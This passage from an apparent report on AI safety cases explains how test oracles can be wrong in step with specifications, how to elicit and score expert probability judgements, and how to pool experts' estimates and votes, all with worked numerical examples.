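Independence is hard to justify, however. If engineers discover that their tests didn't represent real use, they should also worry that they misunderstood the requirements when they wrote the specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that physicists were overconfident about constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, even though rival laboratories around the world were checking each other's work. Barrett and colleagues suggest that diverse arguments might raise confidence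 in AI safety cases, but leave the question open.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model the dependence in more detail. The safety claim in their model is that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The testing leg of the argument relies on a test oracle, the means of judging whether the system's response to each test was right, and the proof leg relies on the specification. In their most encouraging example, either leg alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%.

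That example is less encouraging than it looks, because its figures imply that the oracle has a 71% chance of being right when the specification is wrong, but only a 38% chance when the specification is right. One would expect the opposite, since people usually work out the right responses from the specification. If the association is reversed and the oracle and specification each keep the same overall chance of error, Littlewood and Wright's formula gives about 9% doubt from the two legs together. In another of their examples, where the oracle and specification tend to be right or wrong together, testing alone leaves 7.4% doubt and adding the proof reduces it only to 6.2%.

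### How good news can lower confidence

A pass is evidence about the test as well as the system. In the 70% example, a single pass raises the chance that the test is invalid from 30% to 45%, because more systems pass an invalid test than a valid one. The pass still raises confidence in the system in this example, but in other cases it might not.

If an invalid test passes every system every time, and a safe system has a 5% chance of failing each run of a valid test, a long series of passes can be weaker evidence of safety than a short one. Confidence that the system is safe starts at 50% and rises to 76% after two passes. It is down to 71% after ten passes, 54% after fifty, and almost 50% after a hundred. A safe system would fail a valid test about five times in a hundred runs, so a perfect record is mostly evidence that the test is invalid.

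In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) study this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. They find that even a small chance of a systematic fault makes high confidence very hard to reach. Some analyses of the tests cryptographers use for prime numbers underestimate one of the error rates by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴).

Failure-free testing can even lower confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an assessor is 99.6% confident in the claim before testing. The system then passes 17,921 tests without failure, and confidence drops to 66.8%. The assessor had expected a good but imperfect system, and the example's figures imply about seven failures in that many tests if the oracle was working. Seeing none raises the probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. A wrong oracle suggests a wrong specification, which makes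 a bad system more likely.

Adding a successful proof to successful tests can also lower confidence. In a second example, 10,006 clean tests raise confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful proof then lowers it to 96.7%. The assessor had thought that the program had only about a 1% chance of being perfect, and that an imperfect program would almost never pass a proof against a correct specification. The successful proof therefore raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%.

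Littlewood and Wright found these cases through a numerical search, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. They also assume that a wrong oracle or specification would pass every test result, which makes the effect stronger. I wouldn't expect clean tests to lower anyone's confidence by 30 points very often. But the reasoning is sound, and an assessor can guard against the problem by asking in advance how many failures a good system should produce.

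### A worked example with an unchecked oracle

Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the oracle problem in December 2025 with a small Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts affect which others. Each fact has a table of probabilities, which software uses to calculate how learning one fact should change belief in the rest.

In their network, the specification affects both the system and the oracle, and these two determine whether the system passes its tests. The specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the system has a 99% chance of being correct too, and the oracle about 98%. If it is wrong, these fall to 50% and about 1%. The chance of passing is then:

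| | Oracle correct | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System correct | 100% | 50% |
| System faulty | 5% | 30% |

With an oracle known to be correct, a pass would favour a correct system by 20 to 1. With the unchecked oracle, a correct system passes 98.5% of the time and a faulty one 13.7%, so the ratio is only about 7 to 1. (These figures come from recomputing the network, as anyone reusing it should, because the 33.07% that Bloomfield and Rushby print for a faulty system doesn't follow from their own table.)

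The drop is large because the oracle is wrong about 35% of the time when the system is faulty, compared with about 3% overall. A bad specification tends to cause errors in both. An assessor who treated oracle errors and system faults as independent would put the ratio at about 17 to 1.

The oracle is hard to check directly, so Bloomfield and Rushby add an assessment of whether the specification is testable, meaning how likely tests based on it are to reveal whether it is correct. If the developer starts testing only once the specification has scored well on this assessment, a faulty system's chance of passing falls to 7.6% and the ratio nearly doubles, to about 13 to 1, even though the test itself hasn't changed. (The printed figure here is 13.33%, which has the same problem.)

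The network also shows why the final probability is a poor measure of the evidence. Without the testability check, a pass raises the chance that the system is correct only from 98.5% to 99.8%. A failure lowers it to 53%, so a system that fails is still slightly more likely than not to be correct.

Bayesian networks have a long history in this field. In *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues built one for part of the safety assessment of nuclear software. They liked that it combined a formal probability model, a readable diagram and efficient software. But someone has to choose the arrows and fill in every probability table. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their own numbers were "plucked from the air", and recommend changing them to see what matters. Littlewood and Wright found their own simple network surprisingly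 hard to understand, and warn that people who only run the software could miss its strange results. Similarly, the two reviewers of DeepMind's safety case who tried confirmation measures found that the process made them examine the evidence properly, but that the results weren't directly useful.

The discrepancy in Bloomfield and Rushby's report shows how changing a number can reveal what matters. Their printed results would be right if a wrong oracle passed a faulty system about 86% of the time instead of 30%. That change alone cuts the value of a pass from 7:1 to 3:1, and a developer who has never checked the oracle is unlikely to know which percentage is closer to the truth.

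## Getting probabilities from experts

A test is worth much less if a wrong oracle passes a faulty system 86% of the time rather than 30%. A developer with no data on this rate has to ask someone who might know it. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) repeat the advice that the best questions for experts are about things that could be measured in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. They also pass on a warning that there may be no predictive expertise to draw on when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. That warning applies to the seven-day example, where the safety claim depends on what managers do under pressure.

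Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, accepts that safety cases need expert judgement but argues that people use it with far too little discipline. In his experience, the raw evidence, such as test results, is usually the most rigorous part of a case. Writers often rely on an expert's word for the hard part, which is deciding what the evidence implies about safety. Strigini would want an explicit reason to trust that word, such as the expert having enough relevant experience and a record of accurate judgements in similar circumstances. Safety cases don't commonly include such a reason, and he believes that in many important applications it wouldn't withstand scrutiny.

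This is a position paper based on one researcher's experience, but data support it. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in which 320 established specialists gave ranges for quantities in their own fields, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Only 87 had results that were statistically compatible with what they had claimed. More than half did so badly that a well-calibrated expert would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of doing as badly.

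### What goes wrong when someone simply asks

Experts are often overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* notes that other experts may overestimate the chance of bad outcomes. Applying a single correction to everyone would therefore make some answers worse.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. If a facilitator mentions that a shutdown drill took twenty hours, estimates for a real emergency will tend to cluster around twenty hours. Strigini suggests that an expert's early opinion can anchor a whole safety case, because people revise it too little when new evidence arrives and treat it as a reference point in negotiations.

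Experts may also want a particular answer. The developer's own staff know what the company hopes to hear, and an organisation that has spent a lot collecting evidence will want that evidence to matter. Strigini adds that managers can become more confident in an analysis than the specialists who produced it, as NASA's managers were before *Challenger*.

Finally, experts may interpret the same question differently without noticing. If they are asked whether the developer would shut its system down within a day, one expert might count the day from when monitoring raises an alarm, and another from when the chief executive agrees that the alarm is real. If their answers differed for this reason, it would look as if they disagreed about the company.

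### Fixing what the question is conditional on

A better version of the shutdown question is: "Suppose that next year the safety team confirms in writing that the system enables a new kind of attack. With the current staff and customer contracts, how many hours will pass before no customer can use the system?" This version specifies when to start and stop counting the hours, and what the expert should assume.

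The condition also prevents double counting. Suppose the developer has a 90% chance of detecting the attack and, if it does, an 80% chance of shutting down in time. The chance of both is 72%. An expert who allows for missed attacks without saying so will answer 72% when asked about the shutdown, and an analyst who multiplies that by 90% will get 65%.

Researchers can also ask experts about hypothetical conditions. In one study that Colson and Cooke describe, researchers wanted to know how much damage species carried by ships had done to the Great Lakes of North America. They asked experts for quantities such as the commercial fish catch in 2006, and then for the same quantities if the species had never arrived but everything else had stayed the same. They took the difference between the answers as the damage. If they hadn't specified that everything else stayed the same, some experts might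 have imagined a world with less shipping and a different economy.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend testing the questions on one or two specialists who won't be on the panel. They also advise using the units experts normally think in, since someone used to hours per shutdown will struggle with shutdowns per hour. The panel can also help with the wording. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the experts discussed it and revised several questions before anyone gave an estimate.

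### Delphi, IDEA and a very large elicitation

The best-known procedure is Delphi, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert gives an estimate and reasons in private. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates and reasons without names, and the experts then revise their answers. This continues for several rounds, until the answers converge or stop changing. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a senior colleague or change their minds.

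*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises Delphi for eliminating uncertainty by forcing agreement. That is a little harsh, because a facilitator can stop while the experts still disagree and average their answers. But convergence is weak evidence of accuracy. Experts may move towards the middle because they heard a good argument or because they dislike being the outlier, and the final numbers look the same either way.

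In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts exchange reasons without aiming for consensus. They study the question and answer it privately, discuss the anonymised answers with a facilitator, and then answer privately again. The analyst combines the results. The discussion is meant to reveal where experts have interpreted the question differently and to bring out evidence that only some of them knew about.

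For a quantity, IDEA asks each expert four things in a fixed order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How sure are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes it harder for experts to anchor on a best guess and add a token margin. The fourth step lets them choose a natural range instead of aiming for exactly 90%. The analyst then stretches or shrinks everyone's range to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert says a shutdown would take 10 to 40 hours, most likely 20, and is 60% sure of the range. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 5 to 50 hours. This assumes that the width of the range grows in proportion to the level of confidence, an assumption justified only by convenience.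 For the probability of a single event, IDEA usually drops the fourth step, since few people can say how sure they are of a range of probabilities.

Nuclear regulators have done this on a much larger scale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented its use of expert judgement in a 1975 reactor study and found large differences of opinion. For NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants, it convened several panels with dozens of specialists in total. The specialists were trained in probability and had time to do their own analyses before interviewers elicited their judgements one at a time. Few AI developers could do this for every entry in an assumption register, so most would need to choose the assumptions that could change the decision.

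### Cooke's classical model

Unlike these procedures, Roger Cooke's classical model checks whether each expert is any good. It mixes the questions of interest with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For the shutdown question, the seed questions might be about how long other companies took to withdraw faulty products, with the answers taken from reports that the experts haven't seen.

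General-knowledge questions are a poor test of how well experts judge questions in their own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early experiment in which experienced teachers did significantly better than students on technical questions from their field, but not on general ones. Reputation is also a poor guide to performance. Colson and Cooke report that in a review of six panels, experts' ratings of each other matched years of experience and publication records but not performance.

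For every question, each expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If there are N seed questions, pₖ is the share that should fall in bin k and sₖ is the share that does, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

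T is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates C from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert can be well calibrated but useless, for example by giving enormous ranges most of the time. The information score therefore rewards concentrated answers. If rₖ is the share of the whole plausible range that bin k covers, then for each question

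I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

and the analyst averages this over the questions. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero.

The expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C is at or above a cut-off, and is zero otherwise. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting weighted average as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose average has the highest C × I. The cut-off's theoretical purpose is to ensure that, over many questions, experts get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

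Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions whose answers are percentages. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert gives the same three values for every question. Expert A gives 30, 50 and 70, and Expert B gives 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
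| Product | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

Expert B's ranges are half as wide as A's and have twice the information score, but four of the ten true answers fall outside them, so A gets most of the weight. If A's answers imply a 40% chance that a real shutdown would take more than a day, and B's imply 10%, the weighted average is 34%. Weighting the two experts equally would give 25%.

Calibration affects the weights more than information does because calibration scores change much faster. If B had missed six answers instead of four and A's results were the same, B's calibration score would fall to about 0.002 and B's weight to less than half a percent. In the Great Lakes study, the calibration scores of nine experts ranged from 0.45 to about a billionth. Seven of them received no weight, and the other two received 65% and 35%.

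With so few questions, the scores are rough. Expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect score would require fractional numbers of true answers in the bins. Expert B's 0.10 is arguably too high, since a calibrated expert would miss four or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. The chi-squared curve is accurate only for much larger numbers of questions. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with identical ranges, one of whom has four best guesses that are exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true value equal to the best guess is counted in the lower bin. They advise against reading much into differences between scores that are all above 0.05.

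Cooke's model is built for quantities, which is a more serious limitation for safety cases because many assumptions are either true or false, such as that the test conditions match real use. Hanea and Nane say that a version for such questions exists, but that analysts have rarely used it and it needs many more seed questions. Sometimes the analyst can replace the assumption with a quantity, such as the number of hours to shut down. When that isn't possible, Cooke's model, the best-tested method of weighting experts, doesn't directly apply.

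### Do the weights work on new questions?

In early comparisons, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects that these comparisons may have favoured Cooke's method, because they used his own score and tested the weights on the same seed questions that had set them.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) reports a fairer test on 33 later studies. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the result on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. An earlier analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues found the same in 45 of 62 studies.

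Performance weighting's typical combined score was 3.4 times that of equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on held-out questions. Its answers were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was about three quarters of the equal-weight score. So the method gained mostly by giving narrower ranges, which were somewhat less reliable. That may be worthwhile for planning a fishery, but a safety assessor often cares most about the bad outcomes that a narrow range leaves out.

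Other researchers have found less benefit from performance weights. Robert Clemen found that they did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and a later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Both analyses left out one seed question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the question is used for scoring. The objection is sound, though Cooke is defending his own method.

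Asking experts for ranges may improve predictions more than weighting the experts by performance. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used the average of experts' best guesses as a baseline. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved predictions by 46%. Weighting by performance raised the improvement to 65%. A developer who can't find good seed questions can therefore still get much of the benefit by asking for ranges instead of single numbers.

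The held-out questions in all these tests were still seed questions, so the tests didn't measure how well experts did on the real ones. Analysts turn to experts when there are no data on the real question, so they rarely find out who was right about it. Researchers later observed the quantities of interest in only two of the 45 early studies, and in none of the 33 later ones. Hanea and Nane say one of the model's main assumptions is that skill on seed questions predicts skill on the real ones. They also cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. That is worrying for safety cases, which can depend heavily on whether two assumptions would fail together.

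The seed questions may not be independent either. Suppose all ten are about product withdrawals in a year when a new law made every company slower. A well-calibrated expert could miss most of them because of that one surprise. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated this kind of dependence and found that a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts could reject up to 68%. For three real studies, Calleo's baseline estimate was that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

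### Forecasters' recent record on AI

Superforecasters are chosen for their excellent record at predicting geopolitical events, so their AI forecasts test whether that skill carries over to another subject. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reports that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they predicted within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

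Some of the misses were very large. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium problems, a famous set that carries a million-dollar prize for each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

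Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

A simple count of misses makes the forecasters' record look worse than it is. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them depended on the same unknown, the overall pace of AI progress. One unexpectedly fast period could make even a well-calibrated forecaster wrong about mathematics, programming and company revenue at once. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

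Even so, many safety arguments for AI assume that a system can't yet do something dangerous, and an expert who underestimates progress will be too confident in that assumption. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It reached that level in April. A developer who had relied on this forecast and scheduled the next review for December would have used an outdated safety case for eight months.

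For a fast-moving system, it therefore makes sense to ask experts when it will cross a dangerous threshold, and to schedule the review for the early end of their range instead of the middle. The analyst can also ask how likely the current trend is to continue, speed up or slow down, and get a separate estimate for each case. An expert who thinks a score will be either 20% or 80% shouldn't answer "about 50%" with a narrow range, because that range excludes both outcomes the expert expects.

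Moving every estimate towards faster progress would be a mistake. Todd thinks his later forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. Correctly predicting test scores also doesn't show that someone is good at judging how much harm a system could do, or how quickly a company would switch it off.

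## Combining the judgements of several experts and several risk models

Suppose three experts assess the seven-day claim, that a developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within a week. They put the chance that the claim is false at 1%, 5% and 30%. The developer will deploy the system only if that chance is below 10%, so someone has to combine the three estimates into one.

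A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights it gives (1 + 5 + 30)/3, or 12%, so the developer shouldn't deploy. The weights can also differ, for instance if the analyst bases them on the experts' scores on seed questions, as in Cooke's classical model.

A logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average of the probabilities, rescaled so that all the outcomes sum to one. For a claim that is either true or false, it is easiest to work with odds. The experts' odds that the claim is false are 1:99, 5:95 and 30:70, or 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. Multiplying these gives 0.000228, and the cube root of that is 0.0611. Odds of 0.0611 are a probability of 0.0611/1.0611, or about 5.8%, so now the developer can deploy. (This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, which is where the name comes from.)

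### What each pool keeps and loses

The logarithmic pool is lower here because it gives more influence to the expert who said 1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they assign low probabilities, and suggests this may be why logarithmic pools have typically beaten linear pools on real forecasts.

A logarithmic pool can give too much influence to a low probability that has little basis. NASA's engineers estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100, and its managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. With equal weights, a linear pool gives 1 in 200 and a logarithmic pool gives about 1 in 3,100, because the managers' unfounded figure counts for much more in the logarithmic pool.

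A single expert can have a veto in a logarithmic pool. If the most optimistic of the three experts says 0% instead of 1%, the logarithmic pool drops to zero, while the linear pool only falls from 12% to 11.7%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the logarithmic pool is undefined. An analyst can replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. One in 10,000 gives a pooled chance of 1.3%, and one in a million gives 0.3%.

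The logarithmic pool does have the advantage of giving the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose the developer fails a shutdown drill, and such a failure is four times as likely if the claim is false. If the three experts each update on the failure and the analyst then averages their answers, the linear pool gives a 28% probability that the claim is false. If the analyst averages first and then updates the 12%, it gives 35%. Under the linear pool, a developer with bad news would therefore do better to announce it before the pooling. The logarithmic pool gives about 20% in either order. Dietrich and List defend external Bayesianity in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), partly because it removes this opportunity for manipulation.

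The linear pool has an advantage when a claim can fail in more than one way, because it gives the same total chance of failure whether the analyst pools the causes together or separately. Suppose two experts each put the chance of failure at 20%. One assigns 19% to monitoring and 1% to a late shutdown, and the other assigns the reverse. If the analyst pools only "fails" and "holds", both methods give 20%. If the analyst pools the three outcomes separately and then adds up the failures, the linear pool still gives 20%, but the logarithmic pool gives 9.8%, even though the experts disagree only about how the system would fail.

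*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that no formula has both properties. Adopting one expert's view does, but that isn't really pooling. The paper also cites an objection from the statistician Dennis Lindley and others that the pooled probabilities aren't any one person's beliefs, so they needn't behave as if they were. That is reasonable if the pooled figure only summarises opinion, but a developer who deploys a system because the figure is 5.8% is acting on it as a belief, and should care if it depends on how someone listed the outcomes.

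### Going beyond what the experts say

Both pools give 90% when every expert says 90%. Dietrich and List argue that this is right if the experts have all seen the same evidence, but too cautious if each has different evidence. Suppose three experts start at 50%, and each moves to 90% after finding separate evidence that favours a claim by 9 to 1. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply the odds to get 729 to 1, or 99.9%.

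Forecasters allow for this by extremizing, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor greater than one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) cites two studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. A factor of 2 would lower the 5.8% for the seven-day claim to 0.4%.

I would be very reluctant to extremize a safety estimate. Extremizing assumes that the experts have separate evidence and aren't already overconfident, but most of the specialists in Colson and Cooke's review were overconfident. The simple formula also moves the result away from 50%, when it should move it away from the probability the experts started from.

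Suppose everyone knows that 1% of claims like this one turn out to be false. Three experts then investigate separately, and each reports a 5% chance that this one is false, so each has found evidence that multiplies the starting odds by about 5.2. Extremizing their shared answer by a factor of 2 gives 0.3%, which is below the 1% they started with. The right calculation multiplies the starting odds of 1:99 by 5.2 three times and gives 59%. Averaging gives 5%, which doesn't account for three experts independently finding reasons to worry.

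### Matching the rule to the situation

Tammet and colleagues published their paper in August 2026. They argue that there is no best pooling rule, because the right one depends on what the numbers mean and how the sources are related. Given reports of 30% and 80%, the rules they consider return anything from 55% to 86%, if one leaves out a rule that serves only as an upper bound. For experts judging the same claim, three situations matter most:

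| Situation | Exact rule | Result for 30% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Each report is right under a different assumption, and only one assumption holds | Linear pool, weighted by how likely each assumption is | 55% |
| Both reports rest on the same evidence | Logarithmic pool | 57% |
| The reports rest on separate evidence, and both experts started at 50% | Multiply the odds | 63% |

Their example of the top row is a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and each is equally likely to be meant, the overall probability of a yes is 55%. Dietrich and List had concluded that linear pooling could be defended as fair to the experts but not as a way of getting the right answer. They considered only experts whose evidence was either identical or completely separate, so they left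 out this situation.

Experts in safety cases often disagree because they make different assumptions. For example, one expert might put the risk at 1% because she assumes that staff would act in an emergency as they did in the drill, while another puts it at 30% because he assumes that they would hesitate. Only one of them can be right about the staff, so the analyst should average the two estimates, weighted by how likely staff are to hesitate, and should not use a logarithmic pool.

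Tammet and colleagues simulated each situation and measured how much worse the results were under the wrong rules. In one test, a betting game, a player divides their money between yes and no according to the pooled probability. When the sources had separate evidence, a player who averaged the sources' reports ended 100 rounds with about 1/478 as much money as a player who multiplied the odds. When only one of two reports applied, the player who multiplied the odds lost money overall.

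They also simulated a choice between sending an AI system's answer to a human reviewer and releasing it unchecked. When a review cost half as much as releasing a faulty answer, averaging, logarithmic pooling and multiplying the odds led to the same decisions. With two reports, all three rules give more than 50% exactly when the reports add up to more than 100%. When a review cost a fifth as much, averaging sources that had separate evidence raised the avoidable cost by about 10%. Safety decisions usually depend on thresholds far from 50%, so the choice of rule matters more for them than counting right and wrong answers would suggest.

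The simulations assume that the analyst knows which situation applies, and Tammet and colleagues don't study how to find out. Real panels are also usually a mixture, in which the experts have read the same test report but each knows a few things the others don't. In a simulation of such a panel, the best single extremizing factor was 1.2, and it still left a noticeable error because the right adjustment changed from case to case. An analyst can reduce the problem by asking the experts what their numbers are based on before choosing a formula.

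### Pooling premises or conclusions

Most safety claims depend on several premises, so the analyst also has to decide when to pool the experts' judgements. Suppose the seven-day claim depends on two independent premises, that monitoring detects the attack and that the company then shuts down in time. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.9.

If each expert multiplies their own probabilities for the two premises, both get 0.45 for the claim, and averaging their results also gives 0.45. If the analyst first averages the experts' probabilities for each premise, each premise gets 0.7, and the claim gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Logarithmic pooling widens the gap, giving 0.45 if the experts multiply first and 0.56 if the analyst pools the premises first.

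For linear pools with equal weights, the gap equals the covariance between the experts' answers on the two premises, which is positive when experts who give one premise a higher probability tend to do the same for the other. Here it is −0.04, because the expert who is more confident in one premise is less confident in the other. If one expert gave 0.9 for both premises and the other gave 0.5 for both, pooling the conclusions would give 0.53, and pooling the premises first would give 0.49. The gap can become large in a long argument. If one expert gives each of ten premises 99% and another gives each 80%, multiplying each expert's probabilities and then averaging the results gives 51%, while averaging the premises first gives 33%.

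The better answer depends on why the experts disagree. If one trusts the developer and the other doesn't, one of them is probably wrong about most of the ten premises at once, so it makes sense to let each finish the calculation before averaging the results. If they disagree about unrelated technical matters, it is better to average their judgements premise by premise.

Pooling premises also makes better use of specialists. In the two-premise example, suppose each expert deserves 80% of the weight on the premise they rate at 0.9, because it is in their own field. The premises then get 0.82 each and the claim gets 67%. If each expert instead deserves 80% of the weight on the premise they doubt, the premises get 0.58 each and the claim gets 34%. An analyst who collected only conclusions would have two identical answers of 45% and could not tell these cases apart. Dietrich and List (2014), in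 *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, call this kind of agreement "spurious", because people can agree on a conclusion for different reasons. The two experts here doubt different premises, so they would recommend fixing different things.

### The same problem with yes-or-no votes

Review panels often vote on whether a premise holds instead of giving probabilities. Suppose a system is safe enough only if its tests match real use and the company will follow its shutdown protocol, and three reviewers vote like this:

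| | Tests match real use | Company follows protocol | Safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where three judges can find by majority vote that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable.

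When experts vote on each premise of a safety case separately, a majority can accept every premise even though every expert rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit describe three workers voting on a safety measure that depends on three premises. Each worker doubts a different premise, so all three reject the measure, but every premise passes by two votes to one. The problem gets worse as the number of premises grows. In a safety case with twenty premises and twenty reviewers, each reviewer could find a fatal flaw in a different premise, and every premise would still pass by nineteen votes to one.

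List and Pettit prove that no voting rule always avoids such contradictions if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, counts everyone equally and treats every proposition the same way. Probabilities are easier to combine. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that the same kinds of requirements that lead to a linear pool (a weighted average) for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgements, meaning that one person decides everything. This is a good reason to ask reviewers for probabilities, although the order of pooling still matters.

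A panel that votes can vote on the premises or on the conclusion. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, find that voting on the premises is the best way to get both the premises and the conclusion right. Their result assumes that all members are equally competent and judge the premises independently. Rabinowicz and Bovens, in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*, find that voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable if only the conclusion needs to be right.

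Wrongly approving a system and wrongly rejecting one also matter differently for safety. Suppose three reviewers each judge any premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. If exactly one of the two premises is false, voting on the premises wrongly approves the system 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for voting on the conclusion. If both premises are true, voting on the premises wrongly rejects the system 20% of the time, compared with 30% for voting on the conclusion. Voting on the conclusion is therefore more cautious, but it doesn't give the developer an agreed list of what to fix.

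Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for defeaters, one reviewer's unanswered doubt leaves a premise unsupported, even if most reviewers accept it. Any one of the flaws in the case with twenty flaws would therefore be enough to make it fail.

### Why fifty experts can be worth two

All these calculations get more reliable with more experts, but only if the experts make different mistakes. Suppose n judges are equally good, and the average correlation between their errors is r. If the variance of one judge's error is s², the variance of the error in their average is

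s² × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

With m independent judges it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r].

| Number of judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, the developer would learn about as much from fifty judges as from two whose errors are unrelated. Adding more judges cannot raise that equivalent number above two.

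Judgements should be discounted for correlation between the judges' errors, not between their answers, because experts may agree simply because they are all right. But experts on a new AI system have often read the same few papers, seen the same test results and heard the same briefing from the developer, so a mistake in any of these affects all of them. The formula also applies to panels of language models.

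The value of r is hard to know. An analyst with enough seed questions can check whether experts tend to err in the same direction on the same questions, but a handful of questions gives only a rough estimate. The analyst will often gain more by looking for people who would be wrong for different reasons, such as someone who has run emergency shutdowns in another industry and has never read the developer's report.

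The effective number of judges, m, also helps decide how much to extremize, or move the pooled probability away from 50%. If the judges start at 50% and the errors in their evidence are normally distributed, the correct multiplier for their average log-odds is exactly m. When the judges all saw identical evidence, m is 1, which gives the ordinary logarithmic pool. When n judges have completely separate evidence, m is n. For fifty judges whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, the multiplier should be about 2.

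### Averaging risk models

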